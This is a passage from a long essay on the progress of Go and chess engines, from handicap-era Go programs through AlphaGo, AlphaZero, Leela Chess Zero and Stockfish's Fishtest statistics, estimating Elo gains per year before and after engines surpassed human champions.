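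The gap between programs and professionals then shrank from six or seven stones in 2009 and 2010 to about four in 2012, when the program Zen beat the 9-dan professional Masaki Takemiya with handicaps of five and then four stones. John Tromp, a 2-dan amateur who had bet on himself, beat the program Many Faces of Go 4–0 in December 2010 but lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012.

Progress then seems to have stalled for three years. Professionals and leading programs split two four-stone handicap games in 2013 and two more in 2014. At a 2015 event, three professionals won two of their three games against Zen at the same handicap. The 6-dan amateur Franz-Josef Dickhut beat the program Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015, both without a handicap.

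Wedd rates HandTalk at about 6 kyu at the end of 1997. He treats a 9-dan professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur, and a four-stone handicap as worth 3½ stones. On those assumptions, these results imply that the leading programs of 2015 were between 5 and 6 dan, a gain of about 10½ ranks in 18 years, or roughly 0.6 ranks a year.

The number of Elo points a Go rank is worth depends on the rating scale. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) find that Go programs gained 84 Elo points a year on average from the 1970s on. They inferred each program's rank from its opponent's rank and the handicap, then converted it with the European Go Federation's table. Wedd's list gives European ratings of 2206 for a 3-dan amateur and 2547 for a 6-dan, so a rank on that scale is worth a little over 100 points. A rank is worth about 230 points on the scale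 used by DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo.

The average of 84 European points, which includes AlphaGo, is therefore equivalent to about 170 points on DeepMind's scale. The gain before AlphaGo, 0.6 ranks a year from 1997 to 2015, is equivalent to about 65 European points or 135 DeepMind points a year. Even 135 is more likely to be too high than too low, because weak players' results are erratic and a stone is probably worth fewer points at their level.

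### How the first AlphaGo worked

Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and the company's program combined two neural networks with MCTS. The team built it in four steps.

The team first trained a 13-layer policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games on KGS, an online Go server. On new positions, the network's first choice matched the human's 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier program. Small gains in accuracy led to large gains in playing strength. The team also trained a much less accurate policy for quick playouts, which matched the human move only 24 per cent of the time but took two microseconds per move, compared with three milliseconds for the main network.

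The next step was to improve a copy of the policy network by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, since training against a single opponent can teach a program tricks that work only against that opponent. After each game, the training changed the network's parameters ρ in proportion to

z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

for every move a in every position s. Here p(a|s) is the probability that the network gave the move, and z is +1 if the player who made it won the game and −1 if that player lost. Moves by winners became more probable and moves by losers less so.

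The improved network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. Without any search, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source program, which ranked 2 dan on KGS and ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11 per cent against Pachi.

The value network, which estimates who will win, was trained third. The team first trained it on complete human games, and it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network could learn to recognise the game without learning to judge the position. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy network play against itself and trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game. This changed the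 errors to 0.226 and 0.234. Self-play helped partly because it could supply as many unrelated games as the team needed. The quality of the games also mattered, since a value network based on the stronger policy worked better than one based on the policy that imitated human players.

Finally, MCTS combined the parts. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it as

V = (1 − λ)v + λz,

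where v was the value network's estimate and z the result of one quick playout. An equal mixture, with λ at one half, worked best and won at least 95 per cent of its games against versions that used only one of the two.

The search used the policy network trained on human games to suggest candidate moves, although the self-play network had beaten that network four times out of five. Silver and colleagues tried both and found that AlphaGo was stronger with the human-trained one. They presumed this was because humans "select a diverse beam of promising moves", while the self-play training had concentrated on the single best move. This explanation is reasonable, because a search needs several candidates to compare. If a network gives 90 per cent of its probability to one bad move, the search takes a long time to look elsewhere. This first version of AlphaGo therefore relied on human games for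 its candidate moves and on self-play for most of its judgement about who was winning.

### From Fan Hui to Ke Jie

AlphaGo on a single machine, with 48 CPUs and 8 graphics processors (GPUs), won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When it gave its opponents a four-stone handicap, it won 77 per cent of games against Crazy Stone, 86 per cent against Zen and 99 per cent against Pachi. A version spread over 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs beat the single-machine version in 77 per cent of their games.

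The handicap games provide a check on DeepMind's ratings. A score of 77 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 210 points. Adding 3½ stones at 230 points each makes the single machine about 1,015 points stronger than Crazy Stone. The larger version was another 210 points ahead, or about 1,225 in total. This agrees well with *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), which shows Crazy Stone at around 1900, about 1,240 points below the larger version's later rating of 3144. At the earlier pace of 0.6 ranks a year, a gain of 1,225 points would have taken about nine years.

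The larger version played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, from 5 to 9 October 2015 and won 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap.

In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. Its networks were larger, and its value network was trained differently. The earlier value network had learned from games played by the policy network alone. DeepMind trained the new one on fast games played by the whole program, including search, and repeated this cycle several times. The program ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural networks.

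The version called Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017. In May it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China.

| Version | First played or announced | Main result | Hardware while playing | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 176 GPUs | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
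| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 60–0 against professionals online | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 89–11 against Master | 4 TPUs | 5185 |

Silver and colleagues published these ratings in the 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper. Other tables differ slightly. Thompson and colleagues, for example, rate AlphaGo Zero at 5135.

The date when Go engines surpassed human champions could be 2016 or 2017. A player exactly as strong as Lee Sedol would score at least 4–1 against him about 19 per cent of the time, so that match alone is weak evidence that AlphaGo was stronger. Grace prefers 2017. She accepts that three wins against Ke Jie do not show that AlphaGo was better overall, but AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89–11. She reasons that if Master could win more than 11 per cent of its games against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero would beat him more than half the time, which assumes that strength is transitive.

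Master's 60–0 record is stronger evidence and needs no such assumption. A program that wins 95 per cent of its games would have about a 95 per cent chance of losing at least one game in sixty, so Master's lead over its opponents was probably at least 500 points. That supports January 2017 as the date AlphaGo surpassed the best human. But *Truth From Zero?* gives AlphaGo Zero a lead of just over 1,500 points over the best human, which puts that player a little below 3700 and AlphaGo Lee level with or slightly above that player in March 2016. The rates at the end of this section use both dates.

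### Starting from random moves

Master already used DeepMind's new training method, but it started from human games and kept some handwritten inputs and quick playouts. AlphaGo Zero used none of these. The team gave it the rules, the scoring system, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. The network's input was the current position of the stones, the seven previous positions and whose turn it was. Earlier programs had all barred certain self-destructive moves, but AlphaGo Zero could try any legal move.

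The team trained the network to match the choices of its own search, using 25,000 games that the best version so far played against itself at about 0.4 seconds per move. For the first 30 moves of each game, this version picked moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them, so that the games varied. The team also added random noise to the network's suggestions for the current position so that the search could try moves the network had rated as unlikely.

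Training used random positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one and replaced it only if it won more than 55 per cent. Two equally strong networks would produce such a result only about one time in fifty, so a weaker network rarely replaced the best one by chance.

The 2016 self-play training used only the result of each game. If a player lost after making 70 good moves and one terrible one, the training discouraged all 71. AlphaGo Zero's training used a separate target for each position, based on the search's comparison of the possible moves. Each target also gave some weight to every move that the search had visited often. That probably explains why a policy trained by self-play now worked well inside the search, although the 2017 paper does not test this.

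AlphaGo Zero also replaced the two separate networks of earlier versions with a single one, and it used residual layers, which add a correction to their input and so make very deep networks easier to train. To measure the effect of each change, the team trained four kinds of network on the same 2 million self-play games and gave each the same search. Residual layers added over 600 points, and combining the networks added about 600 more. Part of the second gain came from speed, since one network takes less time to evaluate than two, but Silver and colleagues thought it mattered more that a shared network has to learn features useful for both tasks.

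### Three days and forty days

The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. It discovered corner sequences that professionals commonly play, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. It learned surprisingly late about ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners meet in their first lessons.

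AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, while AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two programs against each other under the same time limits as in the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0, running on 4 TPUs while AlphaGo Lee ran on 48.

The second run used a network with twice as many residual blocks, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting version was rated 5185. It beat Master 89–11 in games with two hours per player, which corresponds to a lead of 363 points. This is consistent with the 327-point gap between their published ratings, which come from a tournament with five seconds per move.

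The team also entered the network in the tournament without search. It simply played its most probable move and was rated 3055, only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used a full search on 176 GPUs. Search added 2,130 points to the network's rating. Without it, the network would still have been well below the best professionals.

### Human games against self-play

To test the value of human examples, DeepMind trained a second network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on KGS games for three days. It then tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

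| Network | Agreement with professionals' moves | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks, three days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-play networks were worse than the human-trained network at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting who would win. One sentence in the manuscript says the opposite about winners, but the figures clearly show this result. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-play player was beating it within 24 hours. Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The difference may not be fundamental, since the stronger self-play network agreed with the professionals more often than the weaker one, though it was also larger.

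This tested only imitation, because the human-trained network was never trained further by self-play. The network also learned from amateur games, so the test does not show how well imitating the best professionals might have worked. Master is better evidence of the value of starting with human games and then training by self-play. It finished 327 points below AlphaGo Zero, but the gap cannot be attributed to the human games alone, since Master also kept the handwritten inputs and the playouts, and its training may have been shorter.

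The experiment shows that human games were unnecessary and saved DeepMind less than a day of training. But that day covered about a third of the first run, or 1.6 million games. At 150 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, a single machine playing one game at a time would need roughly three years to play them. For a team with one machine, human games would still have been very valuable. DeepMind soon applied the method to chess and shogi, as Silver et al. (2018) reported.

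### Methods, spending and ratings

AlphaGo's playing hardware does not explain its improvement after 2015. In the first version, using 22 times as many GPUs added only about 210 rating points. Silver and Hassabis show that the hardware's rated power fell from more than 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee and far less for Master and AlphaGo Zero, while the ratings rose by 2,041 points. The 1,200 points from redesigning the network would account for most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, although gains measured in separate tests do not simply add up.

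At the same 150 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, playing the first run's 4.9 million games in three days would have taken about 1,100 four-TPU machines, or around 4,500 TPUs. The news story *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, estimated the hardware cost at 25 million US dollars. That figure probably refers to the training system, although the story applies it to the four TPUs that AlphaGo Zero used, which could not have cost that much.

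In the same story David Silver, who led the work, concluded that "algorithms matter much more than either computing or data available". He was right about human data and the hardware used for play, but the algorithm needed an enormous amount of computing to generate its training games. The amateurs and small teams who had written most Go programs could not have paid for that computing.

Zen's developers had much less hardware than DeepMind. In February 2016 the program beat an 8-dan professional with a four-stone handicap, and its strength had changed little since 2012. Its developers then adopted deep networks like those DeepMind had described that January. Late in 2016 Zen, running on one server with four graphics cards, won one of three games against the 9-dan Chikun Cho without a handicap. By June 2017 it was winning about half its even games against strong professionals.

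Zen therefore gained about 3½ stones in 16 months, more than four times the pace from 1997 to 2015. Some of this gain came from catching up by following AlphaGo's example, since Zen's developers had a published method to copy and the backing of the company Dwango. The gain still suggests that the new methods would have produced a jump in playing strength without DeepMind's budget, though probably a smaller and later one.

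The ratings themselves remain uncertain. Silver and colleagues warned that AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias" without games against humans, so they included the matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation. Those matches had only ten games, none involving Master or AlphaGo Zero. The 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero implies that AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 4,100. Nobody could check that figure by playing the two against each other, and it depends on a chain of closely related programs.

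A deliberately cautious estimate can use match results instead of the published ratings. Master's 60–0 record supports a lead of at least 500 points over top professionals. AlphaGo Zero's 363-point lead over Master may be exaggerated by a factor of two, as such leads often are among chess engines, so the estimate uses 180. Adding these leads and subtracting the 240 points by which AlphaGo Lee seemed to lead Lee Sedol gives a gain of about 440 points in the 19 months from March 2016 to October 2017. That is about 280 points a year, less than a third of the rate the published ratings give.

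### Rates before and after the crossing

The longer series in the table starts with HandTalk at the end of 1997 and uses 230 points per rank up to Crazy Stone's rating of about 1900 in 2015. It then continues with AlphaGo's published ratings.

| Series | Crossing date | Elo per year before | Elo per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading programs before AlphaGo, 1997–2015 | none | 135 | no data |
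| Leading programs, with AlphaGo from 2015 | March 2016 | 230 (from 1997) | 910 (to October 2017) |
| Leading programs, with AlphaGo from 2015 | January 2017 | 280 (from 1997) | 440 (to October 2017) |
| AlphaGo versions only | March 2016 | 1,430 (from October 2015) | 910 (to October 2017) |
| AlphaGo versions only | January 2017 | 1,370 (from October 2015) | 440 (to October 2017) |
| Cautious estimate from match results | March 2016 | 230 (from 1997) | 280 (to October 2017) |

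The early rates in this table come from handicaps and could easily be wrong by a third, and the annual rates for AlphaGo's versions were measured over periods as short as five months. On the published ratings, Go programs improved 1.5 to 4 times as fast after passing the best humans as they had on average from 1997 until then, depending on the date chosen for the crossing. On the cautious estimate, the two rates are about equal. DeepMind's program improved fastest before it passed the best humans, at about 1,400 points a year, and then slowed to between 440 and 910.

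## AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero: chess learned without human games

When DeepMind published AlphaZero's first results in December 2017, Stockfish and its rivals had long been stronger than any human, but they still evaluated positions using rules that people had written. If those rules were limiting the engines, a program without them should have improved faster.

Programs had taught themselves parts of chess before AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, DeepMind's preprint on AlphaZero, describes Meep, which started from random weights, learned by self-play and beat human international masters in 13 of 15 games. Another program, Giraffe, reached a similar standard. Both programs used features of a position that people had chosen and picked moves with an alpha-beta search, and AlphaZero replaced both the features and the search.

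### From AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero

AlphaZero kept AlphaGo Zero's training loop, with a few changes. AlphaGo Zero estimated the chance of winning, which is enough in a game without draws, while AlphaZero estimates the expected result, counting a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. AlphaGo Zero also turned each position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting the board. That doesn't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero did without it in all its games, including Go. DeepMind also dropped the test matches that decided whether a new network could replace the old one. Instead, AlphaZero continually updates a single network and always uses the latest version to play the next games.

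People still gave AlphaZero the rules, the board layout and a list of 4,672 possible moves. Its settings were the same for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of random noise in the search and the schedule for the size of training steps. Its network design came from Go, although it suits chess less well.

Training for chess took about nine hours and 44 million games. In test games at one second per move, AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours. Because 5,000 TPUs were playing the training games, a single chip would have needed more than two years to reach that point and about five years for the whole run.

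AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second in its matches and Stockfish about 60 million. The preprint suggests why MCTS may suit a neural network better than alpha-beta search. If a program compares 30 equally good moves and its evaluations are typically wrong by half a pawn, the move that looks best will on average look about a full pawn better than it is. Alpha-beta search passes that extreme value up the tree, whereas MCTS averages the evaluations below each move, so many of the errors cancel. DeepMind did not test this explanation separately.

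### The matches against Stockfish

DeepMind published one match with the preprint. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, described a longer one.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | one minute per move | three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB of memory for stored positions | 44 processor cores |
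| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |
| AlphaZero's lead in rating points | 100 (± 33) | 52 (± 8) |

AlphaZero's first match against Stockfish immediately drew questions about its conditions, and ChessBase's *alpha zero comparing orang utans and apples* (2017) collected reactions from chess professionals and fans. AlphaZero played Stockfish 8, which had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), although newer code was available. Stockfish had a fixed minute per move, so it could not save time on easy moves for difficult ones. It had one gigabyte of memory, which was very little for an engine that searched about 4 billion positions in that minute. It also had no opening book, a stored collection of good opening moves. The two programs ran on entirely different kinds of chip.

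The second match dealt with most of these points. Stockfish ran with its settings from the 2016 championship final, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, and both programs could divide their time as they liked. In other matches, AlphaZero beat a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening book. It also won a match that started from the championship's opening positions, though chess24 noted that it was much less convincing as Black.

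There is no neutral way to match the two engines' hardware, because Stockfish can't use TPUs and AlphaZero needs them or something similar. The best evidence comes from games with unequal thinking time. Chess.com reported in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much. A tenth of the time on four TPUs is roughly as much computing as the full time on less than half a TPU. ChessBase compared a TPU's speed to that of a $1,200 graphics card then on sale, so one such card would probably have been enough to beat Stockfish on 44 cores. This estimate doesn't include the computing used to train AlphaZero.

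AlphaZero's lead fell by about half, to 52 points, under the fairer conditions. It probably shrank partly because the objections were right and partly because the games were longer, with 84 per cent drawn instead of 72. The time tests also show that thinking time can have little effect on ratings in very long games. AlphaZero's lead disappeared when its time was cut to somewhere between a tenth and a thirtieth of normal, so each halving lowered its rating by only about 11 to 16 points on average.

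In shogi, AlphaZero scored 91.2 per cent against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, a lead of about 400 Elo points. Shogi programs had only recently beaten human champions and shogi games rarely end in draws, so a better method could gain a larger lead there than in chess.

DeepMind published only 210 of the 1,000 chess games and never released AlphaZero, so rating-list maintainers couldn't test it and independent evidence had to come from people who rebuilt it.

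### Leela Chess Zero

Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, led the effort to adapt the open-source Go engine Leela Zero to chess, and released Leela Chess Zero on 9 January 2018. Volunteers played the training games on their own computers. Leela qualified for the TCEC final in its first year, and over the next two years it played Stockfish in several 100-game finals.

| Final ended | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score | Leela's lead in rating points |
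|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 9, 81, 10 | 49.5 | −3 |
| May 2019 | 14, 79, 7 | 53.5 | +24 |
| April 2020 | 17, 71, 12 | 52.5 | +17 |
| October 2020 | 9, 73, 18 | 45.5 | −31 |

None of these results is decisive on its own, because the margin of error in 100 such games is 30 to 40 points either way, but together they show two engines of about equal strength. Leela took 13 months to catch up with Stockfish, starting from random moves and without DeepMind's hardware. It followed DeepMind's published method, so this was a second case of catching up by copying, much like Zen's in Go.

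Leela and Stockfish were strong in different positions. In *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, a commentary on the 2020 final that Leela won, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler wrote that Stockfish struggled in openings such as the French and the King's Indian, where the pawns often lock together and plans take many moves to work. Stockfish was far better in the sharp open lines of the Sicilian. Leela defended well almost everywhere. Stockfish's handwritten evaluation apparently had gaps that its calculation had largely made up for until then.

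Stockfish had adopted a small neural network of its own by the final of October 2020, and its developers later trained it on Leela's data. It has since won every main event of both TCEC and Chess.com's computer championship. Leela's victories over it have come in side events, including the final of the knockout tournament TCEC Cup 11 and two events of around 40 engines each, TCEC Swiss 6 and 7. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe Leela as often a close second to Stockfish. They developed Leela's recent networks, so they are not neutral, but the tournament results support their description.

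### From convolutions to transformers

AlphaZero used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring squares. With the usual three-by-three filters, information moves one square per layer, so the network needs seven layers to relate a bishop in one corner to the opposite corner. This matters less in Go, where most fighting is local.

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, lets every square draw on every other square in a single layer, but it needs a way to represent how the squares relate to one another. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) compared three small networks that differed only in this representation. The simplest matched the move preferred by Leela's search in 57.4 per cent of test positions, while the most flexible, which learned a separate relationship for every pair of squares,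 matched it in 59.3 per cent. This gain of 1.9 percentage points was larger than the roughly 1.5 points gained by doubling a network's size at that scale.

The 2026 version also adjusts these relationships to the position on the board. Monroe and colleagues put a transformer with 191 million parameters and an older convolutional network with 195 million into the same Leela engine, then had them play each other in 2,000 games at each of three speeds. The transformer was stronger by 112, 111 and 105 rating points. For comparison, they cite Stockfish's gain of about 46 points, measured in a similar way, over the 14 months between versions 16 and 17.

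The change is probably worth less in a championship than the 105 to 112 points it gained in testing. Both sides were versions of Leela, and tests between related engines tend to exaggerate differences in strength. The games also began from deliberately unbalanced openings, which produce fewer draws, and the fastest games gave each side only about eight seconds plus a small bonus per move. Even half that gain would equal more than a year of Stockfish's progress. The gain came from a better network design, which people had to invent, and did not depend on human games.

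Leela's networks have also trained on far more games than AlphaZero did. The largest network in Monroe and Chalmers's paper learned from 500 million games that an earlier Leela had played against itself between mid-2023 and mid-2024, more than 11 times AlphaZero's total. The team used this fixed collection so that it did not have to generate new games. The later 191-million-parameter network learned the same way and became stronger than the network that had used search to produce its training examples.

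### Chess without search

The networks can also play on their own, which helps to separate their own strength from what the search adds. The program can play the move that the policy output rates highest, or it can have the network evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best result, which amounts to looking one move ahead.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish 16's evaluations of chess moves, without using self-play or human advice about moves. They took positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The transformer played the move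 with the highest predicted evaluation.

The largest network achieved a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site it reached only 2299. They suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups seldom meet and so have poorly matched ratings, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical blunders more reliably. All three explanations seem likely. The network also tended to play aimlessly in completely won positions, so when its five best moves all looked more than 99 per cent winning, the team let Stockfish choose among them.

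Several later tests use the same scale, with the 270-million-parameter network fixed at 2299. The results come from three separate tournaments, so differences of less than about 50 points between rows mean little.

| Network | Who supplied the training examples | Policy's first choice | One move ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | its own self-play | 1777 | 1992 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | Stockfish 16 | no data | 2299 |
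| Leela, convolutional | Leela's self-play | 2096 | 2168 |
| Leela's T82 | Leela's self-play | 2292 | 2418 |
| Monroe and Chalmers, 2024 | Leela's self-play | 2347 | 2385 |
| Monroe and colleagues, 2026 | Leela's self-play | 2374 | 2466 |

T82 seems to be a transformer, although Ruoss and colleagues describe it as convolutional. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies the inside of a T82 network, identifies it as a transformer, and T82's rating here is much closer to the other transformers' than to the convolutional network's.

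Search still adds a great deal of strength. With 400 simulations per move, AlphaZero's rating rose from 1777 to 2470 and T82's from 2292 to 2858. AlphaGo Zero had gained 2,130 points from search, though it had five seconds per move and was playing Go, which has no draws. So a chess network alone can play like a grandmaster, and search accounts for most of the gap between that level and the top engines.

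When a chess network plays "without search", the program around it does not search, but the network itself may still look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found signs that a Leela network had learned to consider future moves internally. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that the network's learned preferences can override this look-ahead, so it does not replace a real search.

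Claims about how strong these networks are against people rest on little evidence. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a recent Leela network, playing the move its policy ranked first, won 5–0 against a human rated above 2100. A player rated 300 points higher than the human would win five games in a row about 44 per cent of the time, ignoring draws, so the result is consistent with a wide range of strengths.

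The source of a network's training examples affects how strong it can become. Ruoss and colleagues expect that a network trained on Stockfish's evaluations won't greatly outperform Stockfish. The same limit presumably applies to the newer network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), which was trained on Stockfish 17. Both use imitation learning with Stockfish as the expert, whereas Leela's networks, like AlphaGo Zero's, have no fixed teacher.

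### Rates before and after the crossing

AlphaZero and Leela achieved all their results after chess engines had surpassed human champions, so the earlier rate of improvement has to be measured from other engines. AlphaZero appeared about a year after the version of Stockfish it beat, so its lead over that version is a rough estimate of one year's improvement.

| Series | Period | Elo per year |
|---|---|---|
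| Best chess software, before the crossing | 1997–2006 | 42 |
| CCRL and CEGT leaders, one processor | 2006–2015 | 38 to 46 |
| AlphaZero over the 2016 champion, long games | 2016–2017 | 52 |
| AlphaZero over the 2016 champion, one minute per move | 2016–2017 | 100 |
| Stockfish 16 to 17 | 2023–2024 | 39 |
| Best self-taught network without search, policy's first choice | 2017–2026 | 71 |
| Best self-taught network without search, one move ahead | 2017–2026 | 56 |

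The usual trend would have added about 40 rating points in the year before AlphaZero. Dropping human knowledge therefore put chess roughly 10 to 60 points ahead of that trend, equivalent to a few months to a year and a half of progress. The longer match supports the lower end, though draws may hide part of the advantage. The networks have since improved faster than whole engines, partly because they have grown from 27.6 million parameters in AlphaZero to 191 million in the 2026 network.

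Whole engines did not speed up in the same way. Leela stayed within about 30 points of Stockfish in the 2019 and 2020 finals and was still close behind it in 2026, so it must have improved at nearly the same pace over those years. Stockfish gained about 40 points a year on CCRL's slower games until 2021 and has gained 10 to 20 a year since.

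## Stockfish: thirteen years of measured gains

Stockfish has the best continuous record of progress beyond human level. The project began in 2008, when chess programs were already stronger than any person. Since early 2013 its developers have tested proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays the changed engine against the current one. The code, tests and results are public. But most of the games are between versions of Stockfish, and the test conditions have changed over the years, so the published gains need some adjustment before they can be compared.

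### How Fishtest accepts a change

Gary Linscott, who later started Leela Chess Zero, set up Fishtest, and the project moved to version 3 because of it, according to Stockfish's release history. Fishtest tests each change with a sequential probability ratio test, which can stop at any point. Playing a number of games fixed in advance would waste games, because most changes can be seen to be useless long before the last game.

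The test compares two hypotheses, for instance that the change adds nothing and that it adds 2 points. As results arrive, it recalculates how many times more likely they are if the change adds 2 points than if it adds nothing. The logarithm of that ratio, the LLR, starts at zero. The change passes if the LLR reaches 2.94 and fails if it drops to −2.94. The figure 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19, which is 95 divided by 5. With these limits, a change that adds nothing has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, and a change that adds 2 points has about a 5 per cent chance of failing.

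The points are in normalized Elo, which takes account of how much results vary. Suppose the changed engine scores an average of s per game and σ is the standard deviation of a game's score. Then

t = (s − ½)/σ, and normalized Elo is about 347 × t.

If no game is a draw, σ is ½ and a small gain has the same value in normalized and ordinary Elo. Draws make σ smaller, so the same ordinary gain is worth more in normalized Elo. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* gives the reason for using this unit: the expected length of a test then depends only on the two hypotheses, and not on the openings or the share of draws. After N games,

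LLR ≈ N (t₁ − t₀)(t − (t₀ + t₁)/2),

where t₀ and t₁ are the values of t under the two hypotheses.

A change from May 2025, logged in the forum thread *Stockfish*, is an example. It adjusted a penalty in the search and was first tested in games of ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, with hypotheses of 0 and 2 normalized points. After 31,648 games the new version had 8,358 wins, 8,050 losses and 15,240 draws, a gain of 3.4 ordinary points. With t at 0.0192, the formula gives 31,648 × 0.00576 × (0.0192 − 0.0029), or 2.97, so the change passed. It then passed a stricter test, with hypotheses of 0.5 and 2.5, after 177,720 one-minute games, in which it gained 1.2 ordinary points. The two tests took 209,368 games in total, all played on volunteers' computers.

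Under the same approximation, and if a change is worth the same at both speeds, a change with no effect passes both tests about once in 1,700 attempts. A change worth one normalized point passes 9 per cent of the time, and one worth two points passes 77 per cent. Fishtest therefore accepts very few useless changes but rejects most of the tiniest real improvements. Linscott wrote in *sprt and margin of error* that he had optimised the settings for measuring small improvements, and that someone expecting a gain of 60 or 70 points would probably choose others.

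Developers also use the test when removing code. A simplification only has to avoid weakening the engine noticeably, so the test uses lower hypotheses, such as −1.75 and 0.25. To tune numerical settings, Fishtest changes many of them at once by small random amounts, plays the altered versions against each other and moves the settings towards the better results. It also checks for volunteers' machines whose results differ suspiciously from the rest.

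For version 15, Stockfish's developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept about 200, according to the release notes. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in a year. Version 15 came nine and a half months after version 14 and was 36 points stronger. At that rate, each accepted change took about 4 million games, and each point of improvement about 22 million.

The volunteers' contribution has grown. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that the number of tests completed per day grew by 23 per cent a year, a rate that would give about a tenfold increase from 2013 to 2024. By mid-2023 Fishtest could run tests on tens of thousands of processor cores, according to the Stockfish 16 release notes.

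### The first four years

The usual estimate of Stockfish's gain in Fishtest's first year is about 120 Elo points, but an independent experiment in the forum thread *SF Progression since Fishtest inception* found a larger gain. The tester collected one development version for nearly every month from December 2012, added the official releases, and had each pair of versions play 100 one-minute games. By April 2017 each version had played 6,000 games, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

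On that scale, Stockfish gained 213 points from February 2013 to February 2014, then 85, 83 and 90 points in the next three years. The estimates of 120 and 213 points for the first year are compatible because matches between versions of one engine can exaggerate gains by a factor of about two.

In the same experiment, the development versions of December 2012 and January 2013, which were developed without Fishtest, were 32 and 20 points weaker than Stockfish 2.3.1, released in September 2012. Changes that looked sensible to the developers had apparently made the engine worse. Some of the first year's gain probably came from correcting such mistakes and from finding the easiest improvements, which would explain why the engine then improved less than half as fast.

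Fishtest may not be the only reason Stockfish improved so fast. Kai Laskos noted in the same thread that the rival engines Komodo and Houdini had improved almost as fast, and he credited "competent testing frameworks" in general. Good testing seems to have sped up progress for everyone who used it, with or without volunteers' computers. Another poster objected to comparing Stockfish with Rybka, because Rybka had led its nearest rival by over a hundred points in 2006, while Stockfish still shared first place with Houdini and Komodo in early 2017.

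### A small network on an ordinary processor

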